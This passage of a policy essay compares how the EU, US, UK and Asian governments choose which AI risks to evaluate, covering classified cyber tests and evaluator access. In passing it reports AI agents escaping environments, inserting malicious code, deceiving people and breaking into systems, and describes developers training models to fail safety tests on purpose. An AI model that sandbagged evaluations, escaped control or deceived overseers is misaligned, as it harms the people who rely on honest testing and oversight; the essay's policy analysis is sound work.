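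Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is systemic. If it decides that it is, discrimination gets nearly the same treatment as cyberattack, including scenarios, evaluations and external testing. The difference is in the rule that tiers must refer to capabilities. This rule suits a model's skill at hacking better than its tendency to favour some applicants, so for risks outside the required four, a provider may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. For example, it might set a maximum difference between the scores that identical applications receive under different names.

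If the provider decides not to include discrimination among its risks, the Code does not require it to test for discrimination. The provider must describe how it searched for risks in a report to the AI Office, but the Code does not expressly require it to explain why it rejected each one. It must also keep a record of its key decisions and give that record to the AI Office on request. The public may see only a summary.

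A provider's decision that a risk is not systemic also seems to weaken outside researchers' claim to access. Under Measure 3.5, after releasing a model, providers must give independent evaluators free access to it and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules. These rights are valuable for independent testing, but the Code places them within the analysis of each identified risk. A researcher who wanted the least restricted version of a model to study discrimination would have a weaker claim if the provider had already decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

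### How discrimination left the required list

Large-scale discrimination was a compulsory risk category in the first two drafts of the code. The first draft, in late 2024, had six categories: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation, loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced these to five by moving automated research into loss of control, then called "loss of human oversight". It kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and gave the example of models that many organisations use in high-stakes automated decisions. Privacy and sexual abuse material were already on a secondary list, which signatories still committed to considering.

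The second draft also explained the choice. Besides severity and speed, the drafters had considered whether providers could meaningfully assess a risk, and whether existing work had shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. Ease of measurement therefore helped shape the European list, as critics of short lists would expect, but it can't explain why discrimination was later dropped from it, because discrimination had met these conditions.

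In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the compulsory list to the present four and moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". The drafters wanted to focus on risks specific to advanced capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had dropped. They cited the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, along with the parts of the AI Act that cover finished AI systems.

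Several groups objected within weeks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly by treating a risk as systemic only if advanced capabilities cause it. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among possible systemic risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that this recital comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code in which developers of advanced AI commit to pay attention to the same harms. Caroli was in a position to know, because she had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

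Legislators who had negotiated the Act also wrote a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They said they had never intended the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. They accused the drafters of confusing the question of which models face the extra duties with the question of which risks providers should assess. Advanced capabilities help to determine which models face the duties, but once a model faces them, its provider should assess every systemic risk it poses, including those that arise only because so many people use it.

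I find the legal argument fairly balanced. The Act defines a systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the drafters could hardly ignore that. But the recital names discrimination, so the legislators evidently thought it could meet the definition. The drafters' appeal to other laws is weaker. A company that builds recruitment software may have legal duties about discrimination, but it usually can't inspect the training data of the model it bought, whereas the model's provider can.

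Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues suspected commercial pressure. They report that someone at a workshop for civil society groups spoke of easing requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation. That remark gives their suspicion some support, but it doesn't show why discrimination in particular was removed.

Hugging Face objected to the same draft for almost the opposite reason. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as a compulsory risk because it comes with concrete scenarios that developers can measure, but said the other three compulsory risks set an "impossible challenge" for small developers who publish their models. The company saw little evidence of immediate biological risk, found no agreed meaning for "harmful manipulation", and considered loss of control close to science fiction. It argued that large companies could produce loosely relevant results for such risks,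 while small ones depend on shared methods that didn't exist. It proposed moving all three to the secondary list until a review in two years.

The remark about science fiction has not held up well. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Virkkunen was citing incidents from that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. If the drafters had followed Hugging Face's advice, providers could have left loss of control out of their assessments during that period. This is a good reason to require providers to assess some risks before the evidence for them is complete. The point about shared methods has held up better, since a small company still can't easily invent a test for manipulation.

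Hugging Face had also noticed that the compulsory risks matched those in large developers' existing safety policies. It thought the drafters might have chosen these risks partly because those companies would agree to them. If so, the core may have required less new testing than it appears to.

The critics gained some changes in the final text, though discrimination did not return to the core. Under the third draft, providers had to add other risks only where they could reasonably foresee them. Under the final Code, they must carry out the open search and draw on the listed examples. The drafters added public mental health and concentration of power to those examples. They also added a fourteenth capability, the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and made disregard for human values, such as fundamental rights, a separate propensity.

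### Guidance and enforcement since 2025

The AI Office has continued to add detail through a Signatory Taskforce, where it meets the companies that signed the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how providers could use data on real-world use to assess systemic risks. The open search must take account of what providers learn after release, so a provider that had dismissed damage to mental health might have to reconsider if it found many users in distress.

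The same meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies put in their safety policies. These clauses let a company consider going ahead with a more capable model because competitors have released potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The taskforce also discussed harmful manipulation in 2026.

Much of the other new guidance concerns who should manage and evaluate risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, interprets the rules on who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risks. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from the Commission's AI Office, reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of external evaluators.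 This guidance could improve the testing of any risk a provider has identified, but it probably does little for risks that providers leave out.

Providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls until 2 August 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Critics had already complained that enforcement was slow and under-resourced.

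For companies that signed the Code, the European Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow it, so the wording of Measure 2.1 matters. A signatory that looked for risks in good faith and decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk has arguably followed the Code, whatever the legislators intended. But people who disagree with that reading now have some influence on how the Act develops. On 16 November 2026, the AI Act Advisory Forum elected Lazaro Cabrera, who had protested against the third draft, as one of its two co-chairs.

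### Too many risks, or too many optional ones

Opponents of a wide list worry that it spreads effort too thinly. Good evaluations are slow, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Appendix 1.1 gives about a dozen examples of risks beyond the core four. If a provider found all of them systemic, a single team spending 20 days on each of the 16 risks in turn would need 320 business days, or well over a year. Work on economic security or animal welfare might then leave less time for biological weapons.

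Supporters can answer that the Code is broad in what providers must consider and much narrower in what they must test. Reading the research on a risk and deciding that it isn't systemic takes far less work than a full evaluation. The four core risks are compulsory, so a provider can't drop the cyber tests to free up resources for others. Large developers can probably afford somewhat more testing. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies when discrimination was still a compulsory risk. The argument is harder to make for smaller companies, though the drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties.

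The opposite worry is that providers will treat everything outside the core as optional. The two complaints partly conflict, since a list that companies ignore can't take up much of their time. This one seems to me more serious, because a provider decides for itself whether a risk is systemic, has to pay for the tests if it decides that it is, and has a definition loose enough to let it decide otherwise. In a paper whose abstract appears in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, research fellow Theodoros Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit vague terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact".

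The chairs of the safety chapter may have made it easier for providers to reject the example risks. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They wanted to exempt the hundreds of less advanced models that would soon pass the computing threshold, but a provider could use the same principle to reject discrimination, privacy and most of the other examples for its most advanced model.

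Yet the drafters did worry about narrowing the list, and explained in the third draft that leaving room for other risks avoids "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" while so much is uncertain. The Oxford memo contains a similar warning.

The Code also lets the AI Office respond to new evidence without rewriting the list, because providers must take account of relevant information that the Office publishes or sends them. If the Office published good evidence that advanced models covertly discriminate in hiring, a provider would have to consider it and would find it harder to defend leaving the risk out. The Office could then ask for the records of that decision. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection that the wide list is optional, but it depends on having enough officials to follow the research and read the reports. In July 2025 the chairs called for the AI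 Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier developments.

### Lists in Asia, and a comparison

Singapore and Japan have published lists that mostly concern the everyday behaviour of AI products. Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models, which the government released for comment in May 2025, covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The kit is for companies that deploy products such as customer-service chatbots, and these companies have little reason to test for nuclear expertise.

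Japan's AI Safety Institute published its guide to evaluation perspectives in September 2024. Some of the guide's ten headings are harms, such as toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, and loss of privacy. Others are qualities an evaluator might look for in any system, including fairness, robustness, explainability and data quality.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is the broadest of the three. It covers biased or unreliable output, data leaks, cyberattacks, help with weapons, manipulation of public opinion and the possible loss of human control over AI. It is a general framework for managing risk and has no equivalent of the EU's four compulsory assessments.

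All three documents are voluntary. In the table, "not separately" means that a document has no heading for the risk, though an evaluator might cover the risk under a broader heading.

| Jurisdiction and document | Weapons and cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation or false content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Code of Practice, 2025 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Manipulation compulsory; false content in the open search | In the open search |
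| US: CAISI remit, 2025 | Named, except radiological and nuclear weapons | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| California and New York: frontier AI laws | Named, but cyberattack only without meaningful human oversight | Named | Not named | Not named |
| UK: UK AISI research agenda, 2025 | Named, except radiological and nuclear weapons | Named, under autonomous systems | Named, as influence on beliefs | Not named |
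| Singapore: draft starter kit, 2025 | Not separately | Not named | Hallucination and undesirable content | Not separately |
| Japan: guide to evaluation perspectives, 2024 | Not separately | Not separately | Named | Named, under fairness |
| China: governance framework, 2024 and 2025 | Named | Named | Named | Named |

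## The case for keeping the tests classified

The official lists described so far are public, so developers can prepare for them and attackers can read them. A government that wants trustworthy results on dangerous capabilities may therefore prefer to publish as little as possible about its tests. The United States has taken this approach to cyber capability since June 2026. It has named the subject, but it has classified the tests and has not published the rules for developers who take part.

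### What a published test gives away

When a test's tasks are public, a model may have been trained on them and their answers, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on much of the public internet, where people discuss popular benchmarks.

Deliberate gaming is a bigger concern when a result has consequences. A company wants a high score on most benchmarks, but it may want a low one on a test of dangerous capability. In the invented water-company test from earlier, a model that solves more than 20 of 40 tasks needs extra safeguards. A developer that had the tasks could train its model to fail 20 of them. The model would stay within the limit but might still be almost as good at breaking into a real water company. If the tasks were secret, the developer would have to weaken the model's hacking skills in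 general, which is roughly what the government wanted.

The other argument is that attackers could learn a good deal from a detailed threat model that shows where inexperienced intruders usually get stuck, or from tasks built on software flaws that nobody has fixed, whereas they learn nothing from an official statement that AI might help with cyberattacks. In biology, a novice could easily turn a list of the steps that require expert help into questions for a model. Foreign intelligence services could also study an American test to find out which techniques American agencies know.

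This second argument applies to only some risks. Reading the National Fair Housing Alliance's housing test doesn't help anyone commit racial discrimination, though a developer could still train a model to pass it. The case for classification is therefore strongest for the subjects on the short security lists.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up the testing arrangements in Section 3.

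The first requirement was a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury shares this job with the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the defence department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, home of NIST and CAISI, has only a consulting role.

Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Readers disagree about what the director determines. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien interpret the order to mean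 that the agencies set the threshold together and the director then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean that the director does both. The wording allows either reading, and the unpublished framework may resolve the ambiguity.

Developers then choose whether to take part. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer select together. This early release may come well before the public launch. Its purpose is partly defensive, since a power company could use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over worries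 about innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not entitle a developer to its model's score, the tasks the model solved, or an explanation. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. It adds that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

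Section 3 ends by disclaiming any mandatory licence or pre-approval for new models, so on paper a developer could stay out, or take part and then release a model over the government's objections. That freedom looked less secure after June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the classified tests existed, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As the Brennan Center notes, developers know that they could face legal and financial retaliation if they go ahead without the government's approval. Keeping a threshold secret is easier to defend when crossing it has few consequences for a company, and after June no company could be sure the consequences would be small.

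According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the arrangement could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short. The paper also points out that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for malicious actors. Classified testing therefore depends on the government keeping those systems secure.

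### Reports paused and a framework withheld

On 9 June, a week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told CAISI, the government's AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. The story cited unnamed sources. Gil's (2026) summary of it, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The officials were reportedly worried about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

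The pause kept test results from being published, and such results can help defenders as well as attackers. Ted Budd, a senator who supports the order's security aims, made this point in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI had published evaluations showing serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so American businesses could avoid unsafe products. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and argued that its findings also help private evaluators and benchmark developers. By August, other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

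On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, a White House official said the administration had finalised the cyber tests. The official did not immediately give details of the metrics or say how the government would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished five weeks later.

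Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had meanwhile requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the group supports rigorous government testing of frontier models but objects that officials can now influence which products companies release and which customers get them first, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The group also fears that an administration with a record of punishing companies could use secret rules to do so again. In its complaint, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

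The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". In September, the two sides agreed on what the government would produce next. But in a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

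The letter came with an index of what the government was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. There are 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials cited national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, is the only record that officials listed on the legal authority for the framework.
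- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between June and September, about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. Officials said they had derived the names from confidential customer lists.

The government maintained that it could not separate any part of these records for release. Seven pages could hardly contain a full set of hacking tasks, so the framework is probably mostly rules about who submits what, when, and with what protections. Some of those rules might reveal the threshold, but it is hard to see how a developer could train for a rule about deadlines or how an attacker could use one.

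### Hiding the risk, the threshold or the test items

A government can hide the risk it is worried about, the threshold, or the test's tasks and their solutions. Distinguishing these clarifies much of the dispute, because hiding each one has a different effect on developers who want to game the test and on outside evaluators who want to plan their work.

| What the government hides | Effect on gaming | Effect on an outside evaluator | Under Executive Order 14409 |
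|---|---|---|---|
| The risk | Small, because developers can usually guess it | Cannot tell which subject matters to the government | Public: advanced cyber capability |
| The threshold | Moderate, and weaker once a developer has had several models assessed | Can build tests, but not judge which results should cause concern | Classified |
| The test items | Large | Can build other tests, but not check the official one for errors | Classified |

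Hiding which risks the tests cover achieves little, because any large developer could guess that the US government worries about cyberattacks and weapons. An evaluator would have to guess which specialists to hire, and a wrong guess could waste a year's budget. Developers would also have less reason to fix a problem if they didn't know officials cared about it. The order largely avoids these drawbacks by naming cyber capability, though that subject is broad.

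A secret threshold makes gaming harder because a developer doesn't know how far it would have to lower its model's score. This protection may not last, because developers can ask whether models under development meet the threshold. A company that submitted a series of slightly different versions could work out roughly where the threshold is. Outside evaluators have no models to submit, so over time the threshold could become fairly clear to the companies with a reason to stay below it but remain unknown to everyone else.

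An independent group that doesn't know the threshold can still build a difficult cyber test, but it can't tell whether the government would regard a score of 60% as alarming or routine. Nor can it challenge a decision to leave a model uncovered. Officials could reduce the problem by describing the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Evaluators would then know what level to test for, and officials wouldn't have to reveal any classified tasks.

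The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items, since the arguments about gaming and attackers both apply to them directly. But tasks often contain mistakes, such as a shortcut that lets a model find the answer without doing any hacking, and outsiders can't spot mistakes in tasks they can't see. A government can regain some of this scrutiny by publishing a few sample tasks, or old ones after it has replaced them. Hiding items doesn't require an intelligence agency, since private benchmark developers often keep part of a test secret for the same reason.

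### What bank stress tests suggest

American bank regulators have argued about a similar problem for more than a decade. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how large banks' capital would hold up in a hypothetical severe recession. It publishes the scenario, the minimum capital ratios and each bank's results. But for most of the programme's history it withheld much of the detail of its models, the equations that turn a scenario into losses. These models are the closest equivalent to the items in an AI test.

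The Federal Reserve had two main reasons for keeping its models secret. A bank that knew the equations could move into assets whose risks the models underestimated. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said in a 2013 speech that he also did not want to create a "model monoculture", in which banks copied the official models and shared their blind spots.

Secrecy did not keep the Federal Reserve's bank stress test results unpredictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala examined four rounds of tests in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015). Among banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore have estimated its next result well from its last one, without seeing the equations. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested using more varied scenarios so that the tests would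 provide more information. For AI, this implies that the NSA would need to replace its tasks regularly as well as hide them.

Banks also grew more alike while the models were largely hidden. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reported in 2019 that large banks' loan portfolios had become more similar since the tests began. Banks with poor results tended to shift their portfolios towards those of banks that had done well. The finding concerns what banks own, not the risk models they use, and other post-crisis rules may explain part of it. Still, banks could evidently learn from published results what the Federal Reserve rewarded. To prevent such imitation, a government would have to hide the results too, as the White House has reportedly told CAISI to do.

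Secrecy can also make firms too cautious. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyse a theoretical model in which a regulator decides whether to reveal its method. Banks game the test if they know the method, but if it is secret, some avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. In some circumstances, the best policy may be to reveal part of the method. An AI developer could face a similar choice to the banks, because the skills that help a model attack a network also help it find flaws for a defender to repair. A company unsure of the threshold might weaken a useful model to be sure of passing.

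The Federal Reserve has moved towards disclosure, partly for legal reasons. In 2019 it began publishing more about its models, including estimated loss rates for different kinds of loans. Banks still complained that results changed from year to year in ways they couldn't explain, which made it hard to plan their capital. In December 2024 banking and business groups sued, arguing that the Federal Reserve was setting binding capital requirements through models and scenarios that the public had never had a chance to comment on. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and scenarios and invite comments. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal, partly because he thought it would help banks game the test.

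The comparison supports partial disclosure, but two differences favour more secrecy for AI test items than for bank models. A working solution to a hacking task might be usable as a weapon, while an equation for credit-card losses is not. AI tests are also easier to game, because a developer might only need some extra training that leaves the dangerous skill intact, while a bank has to buy and sell real assets to improve its result.

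The banks' legal argument is also harder to make against a voluntary framework. A stress test determines how much capital a bank must hold, while the order expressly imposes no requirements. This difference makes disclosure less likely but no less desirable, and it will shrink if officials punish companies that stay out.

### The critics' remedies

Most critics of the order accept that some of the testing has to be secret and focus on who checks it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the agency designed a poor test, nobody outside the process would have the access and expertise to notice. The NSA might then miss a dangerous model or ask for early access to one that posed little risk.

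The Federation proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are nonprofit bodies that do technical work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, staff and government contracts, and their sponsor agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources, but considers the burden manageable.

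This proposal would probably catch some technical errors without exposing any test items. Independence is harder to achieve, because although the centres would not rely on AI companies, they do rely on the defence department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might find it awkward to tell an important client that its test was poor. The proposal also does little for a university or private firm that wants to know what to test, because the assessors' work would be secret too.

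The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs. This remedy is more open, since a hospital or water company could check whether it qualified for early access, and outsiders could ask why the government had favoured one firm over another. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the hacking tasks.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is more concerned about what the order leaves out. In its commentary, the researcher Theo Bearman argues that decisions about covered models should also consider CBRN capabilities and a model's ability to speed up AI research by itself. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall outside the framework. His colleague Joe O'Brien adds that the NSA should test models that companies never plan to release, since developers use their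 most capable models internally first, often long before the public sees them.

Bearman also wants qualified third-party evaluators to have access to models, because government testers may not keep up with the number of new ones. Evaluators who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time allowed. He thinks longer access would help, and that agencies should at least be able to use all 30 days. He also asks for clear expectations about how developers will act on the findings before they release a model more widely, because secret tests protect nobody if they don't affect the release, and the public couldn't find out whether they had.

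These remedies can conflict, because each new subject or evaluator is another person who could leak the tasks. A government could reduce this risk by sharing models instead of tasks. Third-party evaluators would run their own tests on the same unreleased model, and a large gap between their results and the NSA's would be a reason to look for a mistake. If both groups kept their tasks private, developers could not train for either test.

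### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The administration has since asked companies to accept another kind of outside check. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The companies also committed to protect against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October the White House AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

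The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for its four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. There is no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies have also set a January date for board reviews, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

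The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who starts in December will have to wait for the standards or agree with the company on what to examine. The accord also covers different matters from the order, so an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models properly without learning whether the NSA considers any of them dangerous. The usual reasons for classifying a test barely apply to the minimum standards, because they describe what companies should do, not how to attack anything. If the administration publishes them, outside evaluators will at least know which controls it expects companies to have.

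## The case for leaving evaluators free to choose

A government can put a risk on a public list or in a classified test only if it already knows about the risk. Supporters of a fourth approach doubt that officials know enough to do this well. AI models keep acquiring abilities that surprise their developers, and the most damaging one may be one that no committee has considered. On this view, governments should secure access to models, protection from lawsuits and a reliable income for evaluators, and then let them choose what to evaluate.

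### Risks that nobody has listed

Even experts can misjudge which risks belong on a list, as Hugging Face did with loss of control, and the EU's drafters kept revising theirs until the final version. Lists also change slowly, while an evaluator who notices something strange can start testing it the same week. The Oxford memo makes a milder version of this argument when it warns that overconfident guidance can discourage experiments.

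*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives this argument a theoretical basis. When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. Failure doesn't show that it can't do the task, because different tools or further training might have led to success. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

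Evaluators have to think of a threat before they can test for it, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that people will probably overlook some threats because models learn from different material than humans do. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no biologist has seen. An official list could not include a test for that threat until someone had noticed it.

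This is a good argument for having many evaluators with different backgrounds, but a weaker one for freedom alone, since evaluators who trained in the same places and rely on the same funders may all choose similar subjects. The GPT-4 Turbo example even favors government guidance, because the improvement came from concentrated work on one well-defined subject, and a government could encourage such work by naming the subject. If every evaluator studied something different, they might produce many shallow tests that each underestimated what models can do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way to make AI safe. They don't recommend free choice as a solution, and the limits they describe would remain no matter who chose the targets.

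Another reason to leave evaluators some freedom is that evaluation methods are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. If a government prescribed a test for loss of control today, it would probably be a poor one. But Cotra is clear about which risk needs studying, so her argument is better support for letting evaluators choose their methods than for letting them choose what to evaluate.

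Some evaluators think access to models matters more than who chooses what to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and so could not have caught the recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive or work against their developers, is also concerned about internal use before release. Even the best list of risks would be of little help to evaluators who got access only after the harm had occurred.

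### Setting an outcome and letting others check it

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more formal division of work called regulatory markets. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that it believes can achieve it. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking companies, and the government monitors their results and can withdraw their licences.

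Self-driving cars are an easy case. A government could set a maximum number of serious injuries per million miles. One private regulator might test cars in simulations and another might inspect the maker's software. Officials would then count the injuries to find out which method worked.

It is harder to see how a government could set an outcome for general-purpose models without naming a risk. California's SB 53 would come close if it defined catastrophic risk only by the scale of death, injury or property damage, without naming any conduct. The definition would then cover any cause, including causes nobody has imagined, but it would still leave out discrimination and loss of privacy. A government can therefore leave the cause of harm open, but it still has to decide which kinds of harm count.

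A government also can't judge private regulators by counting catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. It would have to judge their forecasts or tests instead, which requires its own view of which tests are good. Companies might also choose the most lenient regulator, just as banks could shop around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing to prevent this, so officials would need less technical knowledge under their proposal, but they would still need some.

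### Legal protection for research

Evaluators who don't work with a developer often take a legal risk. To test whether a model can be made to help with something harmful, they usually have to get around its safeguards, which many leading developers' terms of service forbid. The developer could close their accounts or sue them. University researchers usually can't get a waiver like CAISI's.

In 2024 about 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith, follow agreed rules and report problems responsibly. They took the idea from computer security, where such protections are well established. In 2022, for instance, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research.

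The department defined that research as testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws, which leaves out much of what AI evaluators study. Suppose a researcher opens 200 accounts under different names to see whether a chatbot gives worse loan advice to some ethnic groups. If it does, the researcher has found a serious problem but not a security flaw. The same is true of a researcher who shows that a model encourages teenagers to harm themselves. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms of service.

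A safe harbour limited to security works somewhat like a short list of risks, because it makes research on hacking legally safer than research on discrimination. The protection in the EU's Code of Practice is broader but tied to the systemic risks a provider has identified. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by judging good faith by how researchers behave, whatever subject they study. They could require researchers to leave other users' data alone, warn the company before publishing and stop once they have shown that a problem exists.

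Even with legal protection, researchers need the developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model or one without safeguards. OpenAI described its external testing around the time of GPT-5 as open-ended and said that outside teams applied their own methods. But the teams had more freedom over how to test than what to test, since each assessed a particular capability, such as deception, offensive hacking or planning laboratory work.

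### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading developers began to let evaluators work inside their offices. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised something similar.

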